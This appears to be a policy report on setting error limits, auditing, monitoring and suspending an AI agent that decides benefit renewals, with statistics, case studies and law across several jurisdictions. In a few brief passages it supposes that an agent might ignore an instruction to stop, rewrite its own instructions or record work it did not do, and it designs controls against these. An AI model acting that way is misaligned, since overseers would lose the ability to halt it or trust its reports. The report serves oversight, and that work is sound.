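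Automated checks can cover every case, starting with the log checks from the acceptance test. Pan and colleagues recommend adding a monitor for sequences of actions that look ordinary individually but together depart from the task. A language model can also check the letters, though it will find different faults from the log checks. When Maiorano compared a language-model judge with a release test based largely on system records, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. The judge couldn't detect delays or misrouted requests from the text, but it found poor content that the other checks had missed.

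### What a monthly audit can detect

If the office audits enough renewals each month to include 200 from eligible people, it can expect an average of 2 wrongful refusals if the rate is still 1%, and 6 if it has risen to 3%. If the office stops the system whenever an audit finds 6 or more, it will have a false alarm in 1.6% of months while the rate is 1%, or about once in five years. Once the rate has risen to 3%, each monthly audit has a 56% chance of triggering a stop.

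About 133 extra people lose their benefit with each month of delay. There is a 20% chance that the first two audits both miss the rise. By the third audit, 400 extra people would have lost their benefit, which is over the cap.

A larger audit detects the rise sooner, but the reviewers' time is expensive:

| Monthly audit | Stop at | False alarm | Rise to 3% detected | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
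| 200 eligible claims | 6 errors | 1.6% | 56% | 375 hours |
| 400 eligible claims | 9 errors | 2.1% | 85% | 750 hours |
| 800 eligible claims | 15 errors | 1.7% | 98% | 1,500 hours |
| 200 refusals | 16 errors | 1.0% | 96% | 300 hours |

The review times are based on two reviewers spending 45 minutes each on a case, and they include cases of ineligible people who are also selected in a random sample. The largest audit would require about 11 full-time staff, more than the office employed before it had an agent.

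Auditing refusals is much more efficient because, in an office that can only approve or refuse, every wrongful refusal is among them. About 4% of refusals are wrong when the wrongful refusal rate is 1%, and 11.5% when it is 3%. But this share also depends on how many applicants are eligible, so the office has to estimate how many people it wrongly refused and divide that by the number of eligible applicants. It still needs a separate sample of approvals to estimate the number of eligible applicants.

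### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots each month's count against the expected value and a limit that chance would rarely exceed. By convention, the limit is three standard deviations above the expected value. For 200 claims and a 1% error rate, the expected value is 2 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 1.4$$

The limit is therefore about 6.2, and a month with 7 errors would cross it. The office's stop rule at 6 is slightly stricter.

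Such a chart uses only the latest month's results. Three months with 5 errors each would not trigger the rule, although 15 errors in 600 claims would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the error rate were still 1%. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* recommends detecting small changes with cumulative sums, which also use past results.

The simplest cumulative sum adds up how far each result is from a target. In the example in *CUSUM*, a paper on early feedback about performance, the target is 90% success, so each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1. A long run of good results can push the sum so far below zero that a new problem takes a long time to show. *Debate*, which compares ways to monitor surgeons, describes a version that never falls below zero, so earlier successes can't delay the detection of a later decline.

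*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formula for yes-or-no results. If $c_0$ is the normal error rate and $c_A$ is the lowest unacceptable one, the score after case $t$ is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

where $W_t$ is the same logarithm as in the sequential test: $\ln\frac{c_A}{c_0}$ for a wrong decision and $\ln\frac{1-c_A}{1-c_0}$ for a right one.

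With $c_0$ at 1% and $c_A$ at 3%, the office works through the audited claims in order:

1. The score starts at zero and stays there while decisions are right.
2. The first wrongful refusal raises it to 1.10.
3. Each correct decision lowers it by 0.02, so after 40 of them it is 0.28.
4. Another wrongful refusal raises it to 1.38.
5. The office suspends the agent if the score reaches 4.5. Starting from zero, six errors within 108 claims would be enough, as would nine within 273.

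Raising the limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. At a limit of 4.5, a false alarm occurs about once in five and a half years, about as often as under the monthly rule. If the true error rate rises to 3%, the score reaches the limit after an average of about 300 audited claims, or six and a half weeks, compared with nearly eight weeks under the monthly rule. If the rate rises to 2%, detection takes about four months instead of nearly five. The gain is modest, and the office gets it only if reviewers audit a few claims every day rather than all of them at the end of the month.

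### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping online services running, uses an "error budget" to decide when to stop making changes. The budget is the number of failures that a service's maximum failure rate allows. In Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service must answer 99.9% of requests, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 failures. If it exceeds that, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

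The budget settles a recurring dispute between developers and reliability engineers over how much risk to take. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that they disagree because managers judge developers by how quickly they release features and reliability engineers by how rarely the service fails. Agreeing on a number beforehand makes the outcome depend less on who negotiates better. Freezing changes makes sense because, according to Thurgood's policy, changes cause about 70% of outages. Google Cloud (2018) nevertheless describes a freeze as a last resort.

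The office has a similar dispute between the project team, which wants to give the agent more work, and the staff who deal with its mistakes. Its formal limit is 2%, but it can adopt a stricter internal limit of 1%, as Google does for some services. That allows 800 wrongful refusals a year, or about 67 a month. If the error rate is 3% from January, the office will use up the year's error budget by the end of April. Real Python's *error budget* describes policies that respond earlier, based on the "burn rate", which is how fast a team is using up its budget. Here the burn rate is 3, because errors are occurring three times as fast as the budget allows.

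When the budget runs out, or is clearly about to, the office adds no new case types, doesn't lower the confidence threshold for referral, and postpones optional model updates, but it continues making repairs. Thurgood's policy also requires a written investigation if one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. For the office, that would be any single fault that wrongly refuses 13 or more people.

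The analogy is limited because a failed web request is usually obvious, and the user can try again a second later. A refused family may miss the rent and not know that the office was wrong. The office also has to estimate from an audit how many claims it wrongly refuses. If it finds 2 errors in 200 claims, the best estimate is 67 wrongful refusals that month, but anything from 8 to 238 is plausible.

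Google treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because making a service more reliable than it needs to be limits the chances to add features. A benefits office that has made only 500 of its 800 allowed errors by December has no reason to take more risks with the remaining 300. It should therefore use the error budget only to restrict the agent. Errors with a zero limit stay outside the budget. Google makes a similar exception when a service shows one user's private contacts to another, and would shut that service down entirely.

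### Changes to the model

To detect an unannounced model update, the office can run the agent on the same 100 closed files every night and compare its decisions with the previous night's. If usually only one decision changes but one night eight do, something is probably different. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent has improved, so the office still has to audit a fresh sample.

An agent can also change while its model stays the same, for instance by rewriting its own notes or instructions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each update and testing it on cases that nobody used to design it. People would also recheck the automated grader for each update, since the update may change the agent's style in a way that affects its marks.

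Lonkar proposes comparing an updated agent's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version as well as the current one, because small declines add up. Suppose the office accepts any update that raises the wrongful refusal rate by less than 0.5 percentage points. Five updates that each add 0.4 points would raise the rate from 1% to 3%. Lonkar supports the proposal with mathematics and a simulation but hasn't tested it on a working agent.

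### A law that changed when the system did not

Australia requires many job seekers to attend appointments and apply for jobs, and penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the computer system, and it kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their income support unlawfully.

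The employment department had intended the amendment to support existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers understood how the system worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia, the agency that made the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". It later accepted the department's assurance that nothing would change.

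Both organisations checked the quality of decisions but assumed that the automation followed the law, so they missed the error. External lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department didn't pause the cancellations until July 2024, almost ten months later, and job seekers bore the risk in the meantime. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about a third came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them immediately, but thought it should have acted without delay once it had draft legal advice in March 2024.

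After the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a different provision, which the department didn't pause until September 2024. An office that stops one type of decision should therefore check every other way its system can produce the same result.

### Surges of AI-written applications

An acceptance result also stops being valid when applicants start sending different files. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, August 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a service received more requests, or more complex ones, and officials or another reputable source attributed the increase to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In almost all cases, people used language models to write text and then submitted it themselves. Some letters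 to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The study can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. It included only services where somebody had publicly blamed AI. It has annual figures for just 25 of the 84, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Even so, some increases were large. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

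In the German social courts, people now contest financially important refusals more often, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have increased.

The content of what people submit also changes, at least where they write freely. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that appeared to be AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before AI writing tools were available. Among complaints on standard forms, the median was 12.5% lower.

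The invented office's renewals can't multiply in the same way, because each claimant renews once a year. But claimants' letters can become longer and more persuasive, and an AI tool may invent a detail that conflicts with the payroll record, causing the agent to refuse an eligible claimant. If longer files raise the referral rate from 30% to 36%, reviewers will receive 692 cases a week, but a team of seven can handle only 646.

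When letters change noticeably, the office should draw new test cases from recent files and repeat the acceptance test. Fees and compulsory appointments are quick to introduce as ways to reduce demand, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. The wrongful refusal rate also excludes anyone who gives up before applying, so the agent could appear to be doing well. Structured forms and digital identity checks avoid some of this harm but take longer to set up.

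### Stopping the agent

The office writes its responses down before it needs them, so that nobody has to argue for a suspension while the project team argues against it:

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 wrongful refusals in the monthly audit | Audits another 200 claims immediately |
| 6 or more | Staff take over all refusals |
| A sudden fall in one group's approval rate | Holds that group's refusals until someone finds the cause |
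| One confirmed error with a zero limit | Suspends the agent's authority over that type of action |
| Serious doubt that a type of decision is lawful | Suspends those decisions while lawyers advise |
| No audit result for the month | Treats the audit as failed |

The last rule matters because audits are easy to postpone when staff are busy, which is also when errors are likely to go unnoticed.

To suspend the agent, the office should withdraw its access to letters and payments, since an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. Pan and colleagues recommend routing every external action through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable. The office can also hold refusal letters for a few days, so that a suspension still protects people whose letters haven't been sent.

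Stopping the agent completely returns about 1,350 renewals a week to staff. At ten minutes each, that is 225 hours, or more than seven full-time people in addition to those already handling referrals. An office that has used the agent to cut its staff won't have these people. After a complete stop, the office can keep paying existing benefits, as it does when referrals pile up. If wrongful refusals are the only problem, the agent can keep approving renewals while staff decide the roughly 270 a week that it would refuse. At 20 minutes each, this takes about three people.

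The fallback team also needs practice. If staff continue to decide a random 5% of ordinary renewals, they keep their skills, and the office can compare their results with the agent's.

### Repaying people who never complained

Stopping the agent protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already refused. As Lonkar notes, restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't undo what the agent has done outside the system.

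Suppose the office discovers the payslip fault only after six weeks. By then the agent has refused about 920 eligible people. If 10% of them appeal, the office knows of 92 and has to find the other 828 itself. It can search the records for everyone who sent a payslip in the new layout and was refused. The search returns about 1,150 people, including some 230 who were ineligible.

Staff can reopen 75 cases a week, so reviewing the list case by case would take 15 weeks. Meanwhile, the eligible people on it would lose about $368,000 a month. Restoring everyone's payments at once would send about $92,000 a month to ineligible people, and that amount would fall as staff worked through the list. The office should therefore restore all the payments first and check eligibility afterwards. It should also promise not to reclaim these payments from people found ineligible, so that the remedy doesn't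 create new debts. The Ombudsman likewise advised the Australian agencies to plan for large-scale remedies instead of relying only on individual reviews.

The office should pay people what they are owed without asking them to apply. A letter should explain in plain language what went wrong and how to claim for other losses, such as late fees on rent. Staff should phone people whose letters come back. Staff should also recheck a random sample of refusals that are not on the list, in case the fault affected other documents.

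If the wrongful refusal rate rises from 1% to 3% for two months and nobody finds a common cause, about 400 wrongful refusals are scattered among nearly 3,500 refusals in total. The office can run a corrected agent on all of them and have staff start with the files where its decision differs. They still have to review the rest, because the two versions may share some mistakes.

Fixing an error can introduce new ones. In the Australian job-seeker system, the repairs for two earlier programming errors caused a third, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. The office therefore repeats the acceptance test after a stop and restarts with a small weekly cap, as HMRC did with its child benefit checks.

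## Who sets the limits and what the law requires

The invented office has limits of 2% on wrongful refusals and 8% on wrongful approvals, but test results alone could not have produced those numbers. Suppose the technical team can run the same agent at three settings, which differ in how sure it must be before it refuses someone. The last three columns show the total yearly harm if one wrongful refusal is as bad as one, five or ten wrongful approvals:

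| Setting | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Harm at weight 1 | Harm at weight 5 | Harm at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,440 | 800 | 2,240 | 8,000 | 15,200 |
| Middle | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 5,600 | 9,600 |
| Lenient | 560 | 3,200 | 3,760 | 6,000 | 8,800 |

Each weight makes a different setting the least harmful, so choosing a setting is a policy decision.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an acceptance threshold as a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. The threshold depends partly on the system's role. In the paper's example, a skin-cancer detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to.

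### Who should choose

A legislature has the strongest claim to decide whose losses count for more. In some countries, it must also authorize automated decisions before a system can make them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. But a legislature can't revise the acceptable error rate for every benefit and every new model, so it is better suited to setting outer limits, such as a maximum wrongful refusal rate for all benefits offices.

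Ministers answer to the legislature and control the budget that pays for wrongful approvals. They also want savings, which is a reason to make them approve the limits publicly. The agency head knows the staff and the caseload best, but usually has a backlog to clear and could be tempted to loosen a limit that the agent is about to exceed. The technical team wants its project to go live, and the supplier wants to be paid. Both can explain what is achievable and what it would cost, but neither should set the limits.

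A sensible division is for the minister to approve the limits within any bounds set by law, and for the agency head to be free to tighten but not loosen them. In a private company such as an insurer, the board can take the minister's place.

Before the minister decides, the office should consult claimants, including people it has wrongly refused. They know how many weeks of rent a household can miss, and whether three months without a benefit is worse than a later demand for $4,800. The office should publish what they said and explain where it chose differently.

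### What the responsible official signs

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard for agents issued in June 2026, requires agencies to make a person accountable for agents' decisions, even when an agent takes many steps by itself. Britain's child benefit checks had no such person. At the invented office, the official signs a statement before each stage of the rollout, confirming that:

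- a lawyer outside the project has approved the agent's instructions and its authority to decide
- the live version, data and procedures match the tested ones
- the test results are within every limit, including the limits for groups
- the statement lists every known fault that is still open, and whom it could affect
- enough trained staff are available to take over

The signature means little unless the official can refuse to sign and can later suspend the agent. It also matters who prepares the evidence. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an assessing officer makes a recommendation, and an approving officer must then confirm whether the analysis behind it is satisfactory.

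### Why testers should be independent

Testing involves many small judgments, and someone who wants the agent to pass can make each one in its favour. Suppose the agent is allowed to wrongly refuse at most 12 of 1,000 eligible people, and it wrongly refuses 15. If the builder persuades the testers that four of those files were unrepresentative, the agent passes with 11 errors in 996 cases. Each exclusion may sound reasonable, but nobody has looked for unrepresentative files among the 985 the agent got right.

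The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires a degree of independence between testers and developers, and formal test data different from the data used in development. The testers should also report to the responsible official rather than the project manager. Developers can still explain the system and suggest cases for the open set, since outsiders may not know where it is weak.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets most suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. An office therefore can't assume that someone independent has already tested the product.

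### The law in December 2026

None of the main rules in these five jurisdictions sets a maximum error rate for an agent that decides benefit claims:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | A threshold fixed before testing, whose value the supplier chooses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Applies to federal agencies | A process |
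| Canada's directive | Applies to federal departments | A process |
| UK data protection law | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 | Neither a number nor an acceptance test, but rights for the person affected |
| Australian policy and technical standard | Apply to federal agencies, with deadlines still to come | A process, with pass thresholds that the agency chooses |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an error limit. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before such a system goes into use. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the supplier must declare in the instructions for use. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effects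 on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and how people will oversee the system.

These duties would prevent a supplier from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. But the declared accuracy comes from the supplier's test, and the office's caseload may be quite different from the test cases. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the thresholds to suppliers, and they argue that one threshold can't suit every high-risk use. That is surely right, but a regulator could still set a threshold for a single kind of decision, as the American disability benefits standard does for human decisions.

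The EU has also postponed the duties for systems that control access to essential services from August 2026 to December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). In the meantime, the EU's general data protection law still restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

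In the United States, the main federal rules are in a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, which IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that decides benefit claims would almost certainly qualify. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They also need a plan to stop using any system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the memorandum doesn't define that level.

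M-25-21 still seems to be in force. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers to its requirements, and no successor has appeared. M-25-21 governs federal agencies, so it doesn't generally bind the state agencies that decide unemployment and food-aid claims. It also gives members of the public no enforceable rights.

Agencies can also avoid some of the requirements by waiving certain controls if they disclose the waiver publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its own AI policy, even the list of prohibited uses. Classifying a system as lower-impact also lets agencies avoid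 requirements. The federal personnel office believes that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to Alder (2026) in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers fully and partly automated decisions on benefits and permits, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive requires a department to publish an impact assessment before a system goes into production and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment gives the system one of four impact levels. Under the directive's 2024 text, a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The government proposed amendments later that year, and its 2026 guidance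 still refers departments to the directive.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's general ban on significant, wholly automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. People must be able to learn about such a decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The tighter restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. That includes health records, so an agent that decides disability benefits would face stricter rules than one that checks only payslips. The safeguards depend on people objecting, so they don't give the office an error rate.

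Australia has no general law on automated decisions yet, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill in September that would require risk assessments, human override of high-risk systems and a public register. The bill was still before parliament in the latest record from OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

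In the meantime, Australian agencies must follow a policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires them to finish an impact assessment before deployment and to update it after any material change. A board or senior executive must govern each high-risk use and receive a review at least once a year. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to introduce the assessments and until 30 April 2027 to apply the policy to existing systems. The accompanying technical standard suggests repeated runs with defined thresholds, because one run may not be enough to pass or fail an AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* adds tests for AI agents, such as measuring how often they complete tasks and whether they choose the right tools.

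An Australian case shows why rules on human involvement have to specify what the person can do. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has used information that human assessors collect to classify how much support older people receive. iTnews reports that assessors could not override it, even when someone whose health had worsened received a lower classification. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors use their judgment again, but as of July the lower house had not voted on it.

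### What to put in the contract

An office has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should include the acceptance test. The clause should state the limits and sample sizes, and make the independent reviewers' reference answers final so that the supplier can't dispute every error. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* notes that many suppliers report technical metrics such as accuracy, while agencies often care about other criteria too. The office should name its own measures, because the strict and lenient agents could both satisfy a clause that required only 96% accuracy.

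The office should own the test cases and the logs, including a record of which model version decided each case, and keep them at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. M-25-21 advises agencies to retain rights to government data and to stop suppliers from training commercial products on it without permission. American agencies must also obtain documents that include benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents can't replace the office's own test.

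The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any model change, perhaps 60 days ahead, and to keep the old version available until the new one has passed testing. It can exempt urgent security repairs, provided the office can return cases to staff while it tests the repairs.

The supplier's payment should depend on the agent passing the test. For a $1 million contract, the office might pay 20% on delivery, 50% when the agent passes and 30% after six months of audits showing error rates within the limits. A fee for each case the agent settles without referral would reward the supplier for an overconfident agent, and a share of the savings would reward it for wrongful refusals. Tying payment to the test also makes it more important that the supplier doesn't see the sealed cases beforehand.

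Liability clauses should be based on a realistic estimate of the loss. Suppose an unannounced update from the supplier causes the system to wrongly refuse 300 people, the most the office allows for any one fault. The office would spend about 100 hours of staff time on the cases, at 20 minutes each, and would compensate people for things like late fees. If compensation averages $500 a person, the supplier should be liable for at least $150,000 plus the cost of the staff time. Back payments are not part of the loss, because the office owed that money anyway. The claimants' dispute is still with the office, which made the decision and can recover its costs from the supplier afterwards.

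### Publishing limits and results

Officials may rightly object that publishing some information invites gaming. If applicants know which documents raise the agent's confidence, or which amounts staff don't check, some will adjust their claims. The office can keep those details confidential and let an outside auditor inspect them.

The error limits are much less useful to someone trying to cheat. Knowing that the office tolerates 2% wrongful refusals doesn't help anyone get money they aren't entitled to. An 8% wrongful approval rate might tempt a few ineligible people to apply, but they would also know that 92% of such applications fail.

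The office itself is more likely to game the published figures, for instance by demanding documents until people give up, so it should also publish how many people abandon their renewals.

Without publication, people may not know there is anything to contest. When Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reports. Some Australian rules are becoming stricter. The agency that runs the national disability scheme will have to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). That notice period leaves people little time to challenge the arrangements before they start.

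The office should publish both the wrongful refusal rate and the share of refusals that are wrong, which is more useful to someone who has just been refused. It should also publish results for each group, so that someone with irregular earnings can see whether the agent does worse on cases like theirs.

### The completed specification

The invented office's specification is about a page long. Its names, dates and smaller percentage limits are also invented. An office would set those smaller limits in the same way as the main ones.

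| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Yearly renewals of a $400-a-month benefit, about 100,000 a year |
| Legal authority | The benefits statute permits automated renewals. An outside lawyer approved every instruction on 11 January 2027 |
| Limits approved by | The minister, on 18 January 2027, after consulting claimants |
| Responsible official | Helen Marsh, director of renewals, who can suspend the agent without anyone's consent |
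| Testers | The audit team, which reports to the director and had no part in building the agent |
| Agent | Version 4.1, with its model, instructions and data sources frozen on 25 January 2027 |
| Main errors | Refusing, suspending or underpaying an eligible person, and approving or overpaying an ineligible one |
| Reference answers | Two reviewers decide separately, and a third settles disagreements |
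| Staff error rates | 3% wrongful refusals and 8% wrongful approvals, from 2,000 rechecked files |
| Main limits | Wrongful refusals: 2% overall and 3% in any group. Wrongful approvals: 8% |
| Other percentage limits | Incomplete files: 3%. Missing reasons, late decisions and overlooked tasks: 2% each |
| Zero limits | False reasons, unauthorised actions, decisions without a lawful basis, and records of work the agent didn't do |
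| Largest single fault | 300 people |
| Acceptance test | On sealed files, at most 12 wrongful refusals among 1,000 eligible people, 3 among 300 in each group, and 12 wrongful approvals among 250 ineligible people. The 95% upper bound for every other percentage must be within its limit |
| Referral rule | The agent refers all debt waivers and any renewal below 90% confidence, about 30% of cases, to eight reviewers |
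| Staged start | Shadow running, then 100, 400 and about 1,350 renewals a week, with at least eight weeks at each of the first two caps |
| Monitoring | A monthly audit that includes 200 eligible people, automated log checks on every case, weekly approval rates by group, and 100 closed files rerun every night |
| Stop rules | Six wrongful refusals in a monthly audit return all refusals to staff. One confirmed zero-limit error suspends that type of action. A missing audit counts as a failed one |
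| Fallback | Three trained staff take over refusals. After a complete stop, existing benefits continue |
| Repair | The office restores payments to everyone a fault may have affected, without waiting for appeals, and doesn't reclaim them |
| Requalification | After any change to the model, instructions, data, checks, staffing or letters |
| Contract | 60 days' notice of model changes, 50% of the fee on passing and 30% after six months within the limits. The supplier pays at least $150,000 plus staff time for a fault its changes cause |
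| Publication | Limits before the test, then monthly results by group, including the share of refusals that were wrong and the number of abandoned renewals |
| Expiry | 18 January 2028, unless the minister renews the limits |
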